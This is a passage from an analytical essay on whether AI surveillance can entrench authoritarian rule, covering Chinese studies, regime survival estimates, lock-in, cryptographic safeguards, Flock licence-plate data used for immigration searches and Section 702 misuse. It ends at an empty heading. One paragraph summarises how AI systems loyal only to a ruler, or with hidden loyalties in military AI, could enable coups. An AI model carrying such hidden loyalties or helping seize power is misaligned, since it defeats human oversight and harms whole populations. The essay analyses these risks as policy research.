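More arrests do not necessarily mean less protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether facial recognition reduces unrest. The study combined news reports of 9,267 incidents in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

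The researchers first found that police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, they looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain may affect whether people protest on a particular day, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

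Measuring whether police purchases of facial recognition reduce unrest is more difficult, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers compared how much unrest different places had when the weather favoured it. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no such difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the difference came from having a richer or better-run local government.

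The estimate of a quarter is quite uncertain, with margins of error that run from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. It concerns how strongly unrest responds to the weather, so it doesn't mean that facial recognition prevents a quarter of all protests. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

They also found that repression helps the companies that supply the tools. AI firms that won a first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance tools to control its own people may therefore help make better tools available to others.

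### Informants and party committees

Chinese surveillance depends mainly on people, according to Minxin Pei, who describes its backbone as "labor and organization" in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). His book *The Sentinel State* estimates the system's size from local government yearbooks, some of which inadvertently include sensitive figures. The table combines his estimates with a population figure of 1.4 billion.

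| Group | Number in China | Residents for each |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic security agents | about 100,000 | 14,000 |
| Uniformed police | about 2 million | 700 |
| General informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 90 to 140 |
| People on the two main watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million | 110 to 190 |

China has perhaps one general informant for every person on a watch list, not counting the specialised informants who work for the police. Most are unpaid. The Communist Party can recruit so many because it has branches in villages, universities and workplaces, and because it controls many of the opportunities people hope for. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 per cent of what the general informants report concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and similar targets. The rest helps officials learn what might cause trouble.

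Close physical surveillance takes even more labour. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one person. Watching everyone on the lists that way would take at least 36 million people, so officials have to choose whom to watch this closely.

Pei thinks surveillance technology is easier to defeat than informants. A mask can confuse facial recognition, aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, and dirt can stop a camera working properly, but nobody can be sure which colleague is an informant. He is right about the informants, but hiding from the technology can be riskier than he suggests, because it works only where the police ignore the gap it leaves in their records. In Xinjiang, repeatedly switching off a phone was a reason for detention.

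His evidence about human labour is also much better than his evidence about technology. He acknowledges that the technical details are highly classified and that outsiders know more about what equipment China has bought than about how the police use it. The yearbooks are good evidence that human labour is essential, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the technology.

According to Pei, the system's biggest limitation is that it watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 surprised the leadership, and officials lost time because the protests began on a Saturday and local police had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Pei also thinks the system could be overwhelmed if it had to watch 2 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent. A regime can survive an unexpected protest, but a defence against a Type-1 technology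 would fail if it missed an attack. Somebody with no record who was secretly preparing a pathogen would not be on either watch list.

### Is AI replacing the informants?

Beraja and colleagues found some direct evidence that AI reduces the need for police. A year after a local force bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. This suggests that the software replaces some patrols while creating work for people who analyse its output. The evidence does not show that the police need fewer informants.

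A lack of money may limit how far the change goes. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of China's domestic security costs, and many are short of funds. Pei expects this to hurt the technology first, because cameras and data networks need constant maintenance and upgrading. Most informants are unpaid, though he thinks they too may want more pay in a weaker economy.

These studies describe an older generation of software. The IJOP app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from 2017, Xu's records of detentions end that year, and the unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020. Police software of that period could match a face or search for a keyword, but it could not follow an argument across a long conversation, as language models can. These results may therefore understate how much labour AI could save now.

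The most obvious way narrow AI tools could save an authoritarian government labor is by reading messages. Suppose a billion people each send 50 messages a day and a censor needs two seconds to read each one. Reading everything would take about five million full-time staff, more than twice the number of uniformed police in China. A language model could do a first reading and pass on only what seemed politically important. It would sometimes flag a joke as a plan, but such errors matter less to a police force willing to question innocent people.

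Language models could also help process information that people collect. China is dividing its cities and villages into grids of about 1,000 residents, each with a paid attendant who reports problems through an app. Complete coverage would take about 1.4 million attendants. Pei says combining their reports is one of the hardest parts of the system. Language models could make this easier because they are good at summarising many short texts.

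Other surveillance work is harder to automate. Software cannot overhear a conversation with no device nearby, stand outside a dissident's flat or persuade a student to report a teacher. So AI will probably replace censors and analysts well before it replaces informants, though informants will matter less as people do more on their phones.

Replacing officials with AI models would also remove a weak check on repression. The Xinjiang official who described the faked checks was unsure "whether it is our conscience or that we are tired", but the faking kept some flagged people out of detention. A model that did the same work would not get tired, and its operators could run it again if they thought it had been too lenient.

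### How much is due to the tools?

The choices that did the most harm in Xinjiang were political. Officials decided that ordinary religious practice was suspicious, set quotas and detained people without trial. Human Rights Watch notes that police elsewhere in China were planning or introducing systems with the same basic design, but the mass detention of Turkic Muslims was a policy for Xinjiang. Pei similarly argues that other autocracies can buy Chinese cameras and will gain something from them, but cannot import the party organisation that recruits the informants.

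Moscow's metro shows how easily a government can turn a harmless tool to political use. The city introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way for passengers to pay. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Former protesters also described arrests shortly before public holidays, when no protest was planned. A Russian law limits how organisations handle biometric data but exempts law enforcement.

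Sania and colleagues compared six systems from democracies and autocracies and concluded that authoritarian effects come from choices about design and use, and do not require highly capable models. The IJOP, which uses simple rules, is evidence that such models aren't needed. They also found features that enable abuse in both kinds of country, and inferred that regime type does not determine the outcome. But they left the features that prevent abuse for later research, so their comparison cannot show how much difference courts, elections and a free press make. One of their cases suggests that outside scrutiny matters. Amsterdam tested software for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones, and abandoned it after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally shut down.

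The tools still have an effect of their own. Studies by Xu and by Beraja and colleagues compared places governed by the same party, and those with more surveillance technology had more political arrests or less unrest in response to the same conditions. Most likely, institutions decide whom the state treats as an enemy and what happens to them, while the tools make finding them cheaper and quicker. In China, the tools' contribution is probably substantial but smaller than that of institutions. Both studies cover only China, so the size of the tools' contribution in a country with independent courts, or in one with a weak ruling party, is unknown.

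## Could such rule become permanent without general AI?

Narrow AI surveillance probably could not make authoritarian rule permanent by itself. It can make a regime harder to overthrow, so that it lasts 50 years instead of 20, but permanence, or lock-in, requires much more. By one definition in *What is lock-in?*, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for "a very large amount of time". A government would have to repeatedly survive every kind of crisis that has brought governments down before. Surveillance helps with some of these crises and hardly affects others. But the danger grows if surveillance has to cover the whole world, and a regime may need to last only until general AI arrives.

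### How far autocracies are from permanence

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Their data cover 4,587 country-years, or about 16 years per regime. If all 280 had collapsed by 2010, the average risk of collapse would have been about 6 per cent a year, but some were still in power, so the real figure is lower. At 6 per cent, a regime has an even chance of lasting 11 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 per cent, nearly 99 per cent lower.

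Suppose a regime faces several separate threats, with small yearly probabilities $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_k$ of bringing it down. Its median survival time is then about

$$\frac{0.7}{h_1+h_2+\dots+h_k}\text{ years}.$$

Any threat that surveillance does not reduce therefore limits how long the regime can expect to last. If surveillance eliminated 90 per cent of the total risk to the regime, the median lifespan would rise from 11 years to a little over a century. That would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but it would not be permanent. The calculation is crude because the yearly risk changes over a regime's life and no regime in the data had today's AI.

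Autocracy often survives the fall of a regime. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* reports that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. New rulers would inherit their predecessors' cameras and files. A country could therefore live under surveillance for a very long time even if no single regime were secure, although each change of rulers would be an opportunity for reform.

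### What has ended such regimes

Regimes usually fall for several reasons at once, so the cause listed for each example in the table was prominent but not the only one.

| Cause | Example | Effect of narrow surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Popular revolt | Iran, 1979 | Weakens it a great deal |
| Elite split or coup | Portugal, 1974 | Weakens it, unless the plotters run the system |
| Security forces that refuse orders | Romania, 1989 | Weakens it somewhat |
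| Succession | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | Mostly leaves it in place |
| Economic failure | Soviet Union, 1991 | Leaves it in place, and may worsen it |
| Defeat in war | Germany, 1945 | Leaves it in place |
| Competition from abroad | East Germany, 1989 | Mostly leaves it in place |

Surveillance works best against revolt, because organisers have to communicate and the police need to find only one of them. But knowing about a protest doesn't help a government if nobody is willing to stop it. East Germany's leaders had the Stasi, and they knew a large demonstration would take place in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. About 70,000 people marched, the armed units in the city did not attack them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

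Rulers have more to fear from their own colleagues. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a database in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular departures of leaders between 1945 and 2015. Another database lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, so the count depends heavily on definitions. These figures cover leaders, and a regime can outlive its leader, but they suggest that rulers would want to use surveillance on their colleagues.

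The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021) that governments fall when people who control enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from telling each other that they would join one, and it watches its own officials most closely. Software that reads every officer's messages would make plotting much riskier, but whoever runs the software can delete an alert or invent evidence against a rival. A ruler can appoint a second agency to watch the first, but however many agencies there are, only the ruler oversees the heads of the last one.

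Surveillance can also make economic failure more likely. Frightened officials report what their superiors want to hear, as they did when they faked checks in Xinjiang, and a government that relies on false reports will plan badly. Domestic surveillance does nothing to stop a foreign army, though spying abroad might help.

### Caplan on succession and rivals

The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world had been lucky. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argued that "succession is the key to longevity", because a founder may be a fanatic, but sooner or later someone less committed takes over.

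Caplan thinks foreign rivals make this problem worse for the regime. To keep up with richer and freer countries, a totalitarian state has to let its rising officials learn from them, and what they learn undermines their faith in the system. If it isolates those officials, it falls dangerously far behind. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and political movement towards world government, which would leave no rivals to learn from or fall behind.

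Succession makes permanent rule difficult. If each ruler lasts 20 years, a regime must survive about 50 handovers to last a thousand years. If each new ruler had a 10 per cent chance of dismantling the system, it would survive all 50 about one time in 200. To have an even chance of surviving them, the risk at each handover would have to be no more than about 1.4 per cent.

Narrow tools could screen candidates for succession by searching decades of their messages for signs of doubt. That would catch careless reformers but not patient ones, and some new leaders change their minds only after they take office. Predicting what a loyal subordinate will do once nobody can punish him is at least as hard as inferring a stranger's intent from video. Developers would also have very few past successions to train the software on. Once the successor takes over, he controls the surveillance system meant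 to keep him loyal.

Caplan's main cases are three regimes, one of which lost a war, so they provide limited evidence about succession. North Korea fits his argument poorly, because it has passed power from father to son twice without AI and despite having a much richer and freer rival on its border. It is also an exception to the claim in *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, that all totalitarian regimes have eventually succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in values. But two successful handovers don't show that a regime could manage fifty.

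Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on foreign rivals. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, estimates less than 1 per cent, using what it calls a "highly simplified calculation". Neither estimate separates out the effect of surveillance.

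### What general AI would add

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that general AI would make nearly permanent institutions technically possible. An institution that used it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Only some steps of their argument depend on general AI.

An institution must first preserve its goals. Computers can already preserve the text of those goals by keeping many copies and correcting any that become corrupted. But people reinterpret texts, as the history of old constitutions shows. A general AI could preserve an understanding of the goals as well as the words. If its successors were unsure how to apply the goals to something new, they could run an exact copy of the original AI and ask it. Narrow AI cannot do this, because applying a founder's values to an unforeseen situation requires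 broad understanding.

The institution also needs a workforce that keeps carrying out the goals. General AI could run the ministries, the factories and the police, and it would not grow old or have to hand over to a generation that doubts the goals. This step would solve Caplan's succession problem, and it clearly depends on general AI. It also depends on knowing how to make an AI reliably pursue the intended goals. If that failed, the result might still be permanent, but it would not be what the founders wanted.

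Finally, the institution must be able to defeat every challenger. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. A treaty or a conquest could concentrate power this way without general AI. Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, combines this political condition with the technical ones. It describes a general AI that has unchanging values and is the world's single highest decision-maker.

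Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup requires. A head of state could deploy AI systems that obey only him, or a company's executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty to themselves into military AI systems that everyone else trusts. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but a ruler who used AI in place of soldiers to take power could probably keep it the same way.

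Narrow AI could partly replace the people who enforce a ruler's orders. A drone can recognise faces and fire on command without general AI, and it would have fired on the crowd in Leipzig if ordered to. But people would still have to build, repair and reprogram the drones, and respond when protesters found ways to confuse them. The ruler would depend on a few thousand technicians instead of hundreds of thousands of police. A smaller group is easier to pay well and watch closely, but its members could also organise a coup more easily, since a handful of them might control the whole force. Narrow AI would therefore reduce the risk of mutiny more than the risk of a coup. Only a system that could also maintain and direct itself would end the ruler's dependence on people, and such a system would be close to general AI.

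Bostrom considers an extreme version of this in a note to his paper. Today, a ruler who killed a large part of the population would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. These restraints would weaken if "a highly centralized AI police force could reliably suppress any resistance" and robots could easily replace workers. Bostrom adds that the ruler would often have less reason to kill, because the police would keep him in power without mass murder and automation would create so much wealth that a small share could give everybody a high standard of living.

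That is some reassurance about genocide, but not about lock-in. If nobody can resist a ruler, the ruler has no need to kill anyone and is as secure as a ruler can be. The reassurance also depends on the ruler choosing to share the wealth. Rulers now have to feed workers and soldiers because they need them, but in Bostrom's scenario they would no longer need them.

General-purpose models already blur the distinction between narrow and general AI, since they can replace some officials but cannot yet run a state without people. How many people a ruler still needs is therefore a better question than whether the AI counts as general.

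### When surveillance has to cover the world

A national surveillance system does not cover the rest of the world, so it would not be enough against a pathogen that could kill billions. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its people, however well it governed itself otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states would have grounds to complain, and probably to take stronger action. With "easy nukes", the pressure on such a state would be weaker because it would mostly endanger its own cities, though bombs can cross borders.

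Bostrom's hypothesis does not require the resulting world order to be democratic or even legitimate. It would be consistent with one superpower becoming strong enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He describes a world government as a possible "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the government might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way to live.

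Suppose that any surveillance system has a 10 per cent chance of falling into a tyrant's hands. If 100 countries of equal population each ran their own system and the risks were independent, about ten would become tyrannies. If one system covered the world, there would be a 10 per cent chance that everyone lived under tyranny. The expected number of victims is the same, but with separate countries people could flee, exiles could publish, and free countries could put pressure on the tyrannies or do visibly better than them. None of this would be possible under a single world tyranny. The risks would not be fully independent, since governments copy each other and buy from the same suppliers, but all 100 systems would still be unlikely to fail together.

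Global coverage also strengthens a regime against internal threats. Rebels would have no foreign base or foreign money. Economic stagnation would be less embarrassing, because there would be no richer country for comparison. Rising officials would have no outside influences to demoralise them, which is Caplan's reason for fearing world government. A single world system would therefore be more dangerous than the same cameras and software run by separate states.

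States could monitor the whole world without a world government if each ran its own system and let foreign inspectors check it, as they do with nuclear material. This would preserve some rivalry between states, but each would have a reason to prevent revolution in the others. If an uprising shut down one country's surveillance for a month, its neighbours would be exposed to whatever people there built during that time, and they might send troops to rescue the government. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop reforms, when much less was at stake. Controls on suppliers create less pressure to intervene, because a government can insist that foreign suppliers screen DNA orders regardless of who rules their country.

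In the comments under Caplan's post on Econlib, reader Herb Kahler argued that a planned, democratic world federation would be safer than Caplan feared. Its constitution could balance its institutions against one another, and it would have no foreign enemies, which would-be dictators usually need to justify extraordinary powers. The point about enemies is a good one in ordinary politics, but it does not fit a vulnerable world. A government whose purpose is to find hidden people who could kill billions has a permanent enemy, and the public cannot check how many such people exist. The government could also tell its opponents, perhaps truthfully, that overthrowing it would leave nobody to stop the next attack.

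Turchin warns that a world government might "indulge in unlimited corruption" and eventually fail catastrophically. He compares it to a mafia state, which puts its own survival and short-term profit first and so makes poor strategic decisions. He also expects that anyone who took over the world with narrow AI would more likely be pursuing nationalist or sectarian aims than trying to prevent catastrophe. Corruption makes permanent rule less likely, because officials who sell favours may also sell access to the surveillance system. But it also weakens the protection, since a plotter could bribe an official to ignore an alarm. If the government then collapsed, the weapons it had been suppressing would become available during a struggle for power. Bostrom notes that leaders with this much surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions about risky technology, and that under a world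 government their mistakes would affect everyone.

Caplan warns most directly about such plans in Econlib (2008), where he says that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. Whether it is greater depends on how likely the catastrophes are, but he is right that the same institution can both prevent catastrophes and cause totalitarianism.

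### Lasting until general AI arrives

To become permanent, a regime that relies on narrow tools only has to stay in power until general AI can replace its officials. If that is 20 years away, a regime with a 6 per cent yearly risk of collapse has a 29 per cent chance of lasting long enough. The chance rises to 54 per cent if surveillance halves the yearly risk, and to 89 per cent if it cuts the risk by 90 per cent. Surveillance that could not make a regime permanent by itself could therefore make permanent rule much more likely.

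A world government would be especially well placed to take this step. Turchin's AI police would stop everyone else from building advanced AI, so the government running them would have no competitors. It would also have a motive to build such AI itself, to foresee new dangers and stop worrying about succession. It would still have to control that AI, with no outside critics to point out the government's mistakes.

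## Can a monitoring system be confined to preventing catastrophe?

A monitoring system can be only partly confined to preventing catastrophe. Engineers can build one that no agency can search alone and that reveals nothing about the people it does not flag, but they cannot stop a government from changing the target if it controls everyone who has to approve the change. Agencies have repeatedly turned surveillance systems to new uses, usually without breaking any technical safeguard. Systems that never collect politically useful data are the easiest to confine.

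### One search, step by step

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general approach. A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is inside. Ordinary surveillance falls short in three ways. Anyone who receives a copy of the data can reuse it. The relevant fact usually comes with many irrelevant ones, as when police watch an hour of video to learn whether a suspect entered a room. And an overseer who inspects the data to check for abuse could also abuse it.

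Suppose a chemical weapon needs three ingredients, each with ordinary uses, and the police want to find anyone who has bought all three from different suppliers. They could demand every supplier's customer list, but that would expose thousands of innocent buyers. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a method for phone records that would also work here.

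1. Each supplier encrypts its customers' names with the keys of three bodies, say the police, a court and a privacy regulator. Nobody can read a name without all three keys. The suppliers also sign their lists digitally, so that nobody can slip in a false one.
2. The three bodies approve a rule, which in this case is to find customers who appear on all three lists.
3. Each body in turn removes its layer of the original encryption and adds a layer of a second kind. The original kind gives the same name a different code every time, but the second always gives it the same code. When all three have finished, a customer's code is identical on every list, though nobody can tell whose it is.
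4. The three bodies count the codes that appear on every list. If they expected a handful and find thousands, any one of them can delete its temporary key, and the names stay hidden. If all three agree to go ahead, they decrypt the matches and nothing else.
5. Each body records the rule and the number of names released, so that an auditor can check how often they search and how many people they identify.

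The third step works because the order of the new layers does not matter. The second kind of encryption treats a name as a number $m$ and raises it to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$. With secret powers $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$((m^a)^b)^c \equiv m^{abc} \pmod p,$$

and the result is the same whichever body goes first.

Segal and colleagues tested the method on a problem the FBI had already faced. To catch a gang that had robbed three banks, the FBI collected records of about 150,000 phone users who had been nearby and found one phone that had been near each bank when it was robbed. Its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had obtained the numbers of about 150,000 other people. The new method would have revealed only the robber's number. It processed 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes on three servers. If the time grows in proportion to the number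 of records, 1,200 such servers could process 8.3 billion records in about a day.

Matching names is far easier than interpreting messages or video. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposed running an encrypted neural network on encrypted data, which would hide both the messages and the detector, but the prototype only detected spam. *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods* (2020) demonstrated a similar system for finding messages that support ISIS, but described complex machine learning on encrypted data as impractical without substantial delay. A language model needs vastly more computation than either prototype. Running the detector unencrypted inside a sealed chip or on the user's own device would be much faster, but people would have to trust whoever made the chip or device.

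### What the safeguards cost

Encryption protects only the people the system does not flag. In the earlier worldwide example, the authorities would still learn the identities of 8.3 million innocent people. The privacy the design provides therefore depends on the detector's accuracy.

Requiring consent also makes the system less reliable. Suppose each of the three bodies wrongly blocks one genuine alarm in a thousand, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the system misses about one plotter in 333, far more than the limit of one in 79,000 calculated earlier. If any two are enough, it misses only about one in 330,000, well within the limit. But then a government needs to capture only two of them. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, again independently, the chance of an abusive search rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The real chances would be higher,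 because a government that can capture one body can probably capture the others.

Getting consent to release an alarm also takes time. A court could review an alarm about a laboratory that has been working for months, but not one about a bomb that takes ten minutes to assemble. For fast attacks, the designers would have to release alarms automatically, so the public would lose this safeguard in the cases where the police had the strongest powers.

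### Searching without people reading

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel, who also worked on the structured transparency paper, argued that automation could make surveillance less intrusive. Software can screen the data so that officials see only what it flags. It can keep reliable logs, and auditors can examine one program more easily than the habits of thousands of officers. Automation would probably also reduce abuse for personal reasons, such as NSA employees looking up former girlfriends, which happened often enough that they called it "LOVEINT". Garfinkel also cited work by Joshua Kroll on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an agency followed an approved rule without revealing the rule.

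Segal and colleagues want the procedures for mass surveillance to be public, so that citizens can challenge them. This creates a problem specific to catastrophic weapons, because a public description of what the detector looks for might teach people how to attack. A zero-knowledge proof would let the authorities keep the description secret and still prove that they had not swapped it for another. But the public would have to trust the few people who had read and approved it.

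Automation also removes a limit on surveillance. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, points out that mass spying has always needed human labour, and that AI can now sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is discussing what. Garfinkel is right that each search can expose fewer people, but officials can run many more searches when each one takes almost no labour. A ruler can also use the system's alerts to compile a list of critics, who are harmed by being flagged even if no one reads their messages.

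Bostrom's panels of 100 random citizens would bring people back into the process by voting on anonymised clips, with ten votes needed to send a clip to the authorities. If 3 per cent of citizens would vote to investigate a certain harmless clip, it has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being sent. If 20 per cent would vote to investigate a clip of a genuine plot, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of being sent, so panels would miss about one such plot in 430.

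However, the low threshold gives prejudiced minorities a lot of power. If 15 per cent of citizens would vote to investigate anyone they saw praying in Arabic, such clips would go to the authorities more than nine times in ten. Citizens also do not decide which clips they see. A government that wanted to harass a religious group could have the software flag its members and use the vote to make the result look democratic.

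### What cryptography cannot settle

| Question | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|
| Can one agency read everything by itself? | Prevent it, as long as the keyholders guard their keys and do not collude |
| Did the agency run the approved rule? | Prove it |
| Are the records true? | Prove who supplied them, but not that they are accurate |
| Is the person flagged really dangerous? | Nothing |
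| Who counts as a target? | Nothing |
| Who can change the rule? | Require several signatures, but not stop a government from replacing the signatories |
| What happens to a name after its release? | Nothing |

The design also assumes that nobody can bypass it. The chemical suppliers in the example still have readable customer lists, and a government that dislikes the result of the encrypted search could order them to hand the lists over. Segal and colleagues say their approach presupposes the rule of law and democratic control. In Xinjiang, where officials sent people to camps without any court, the same authorities would have held all three keys.

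Trask and colleagues similarly ask whom an information flow is "ideal" for. Their tools enforce whatever rules the designers choose, and a malicious designer could use the same encryption to manipulate people without seeing their data.

In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Michael Nielsen asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could both protect liberty and suppress catastrophic risks. By "provable" he meant very strong guarantees, since no mathematical proof can cover everything that happens in the real world. He observed that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet such companies seem to have done much less harm, and he wondered why. Part of the answer is surely that Apple cannot arrest him, which is a reason to keep the organisation that holds the data separate from the one that can punish people.

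In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) compares cryptography to the constitutional separation of powers. His best example is DNA synthesis, where a screening service could check an encrypted sequence without learning what the customer was making. The supplier could keep encrypted records, and if a new germ appeared, an outside authority could release a key, much like a search warrant, to identify who had ordered a matching sequence. Trusted parties could update the list of dangerous sequences without revealing it to anyone else. A prototype by the SecureDNA collaboration already includes some of these features. Such features would reduce the risk to laboratories from keeping readable order records for eight years.

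Nielsen also recognises that somebody with a gun can force a keyholder to hand over a key, and that a thief can steal it. His reply to people who think pervasive surveillance always leads to totalitarianism is less convincing. He says their argument cannot apply to surveillance that is beneficial by definition, which is true but does not show that anyone could build it. He calls the approach "an idea of last resort". In *Which Future?* (2026), he argues that safeguards should work by design, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. He asks whether this is possible and answers, "Not with current understanding."

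Bostrom notes that even a system that stayed within its limits might inspire other governments to build their own without the same democratic safeguards.

### Licence plates and immigration

Function creep is the spread of a surveillance system from its stated purpose to other uses. American licence-plate readers are a clear recent example. Few surveillance tools have a narrower purpose. A camera photographs each passing car, and software checks the plate against a "hotlist" of vehicles the police are looking for (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). Police can also search stored records to see where a car has been. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, has well over 100,000 cameras in the United States and lets police departments share their records nationwide.

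Towns generally bought the cameras to deal with local crime. In May 2025, Americans learned that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, adds that this should not have been a surprise, because documents published in 2019 showed ICE using a similar system from Motorola. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against police surveillance, and LatinoJustice PRLDEF later found that police in New York had searched Flock for ICE. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that by August 2026, police in more than 2,300 departments were assisting ICE, and that their help could include Flock data.

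Duffy (2026) reports in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* that Flock responded to the criticism in August with new auditing and accountability controls. But the company's safeguards rely heavily on what officers type. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, describes restrictions on searches that mention terms such as "immigration". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said that officers had given their reason for a search as "investigation", "hehehe" or "LOL". Some of those searches may predate the August controls.

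Flock says it is the only major licence-plate company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE. That hardly matters if ICE can ask a local officer to search instead. With national sharing, ICE needs only one department to agree. If each of 2,300 departments had only a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing to a search that its own rules forbade, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that at least one would agree.

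Deporting people is a lawful function of government, and those who support it may consider this a good use of the cameras. The case is still evidence about confinement, because the system acquired a national political purpose without any change to how the cameras read plates. Its audit record later helped outsiders discover what officers were doing, but officers could search without the consent of anyone outside the police. Hernandez's *How Flock surveillance goes beyond license plate readers to target immigrants* describes ICE combining the plate records with social media and other public and private data. In October 2026, about three dozen members of Congress complained to ICE that a federal surveillance system was growing "out of sight".

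### Searches of Section 702 data

The NSA's Section 702 program had much stricter rules and could target only foreigners abroad. But foreigners also write to Americans, and the FBI could search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. The FBI's rules allowed this only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

In an opinion that the government published in May 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In another case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight had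 enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search.

Changing a default setting seems to have greatly reduced the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The FBI's software had included this data in searches by default, but from 2021 staff had to opt in. The FBI also required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year. One investigation of foreign hacking accounted for some 1.9 million of the earlier searches, but excluding those, the number still fell by almost 90%.

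This is encouraging because it shows that good design and outside review can reduce misuse even in a secret program. But the court learned of the violations only after they happened, and the same officials who changed the default could change it back. A tolerable rate of misuse also depends on the size of the system. If officials ran one search a year for every person in the world and only one in 10,000 was improper, there would still be 830,000 improper searches a year.

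### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The law's preamble says that characteristics such as nationality, debt or type of car are not enough to justify suspicion. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

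The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is generally not banned either, because it does not assess individuals. More importantly, the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. An intelligence service might therefore be able to legally run a detector that picks out future terrorists from their personalities, although a police force could not.

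The ban would hardly obstruct a system that watched for dangerous acts or materials, since an order for a listed DNA sequence, for example, is a verifiable fact about what someone has done. It rules out some of the least reliable methods of prediction but allows the more defensible ones. It would protect against a future authoritarian government only as long as the legislature and courts upheld it.

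### Anthropic and the Pentagon

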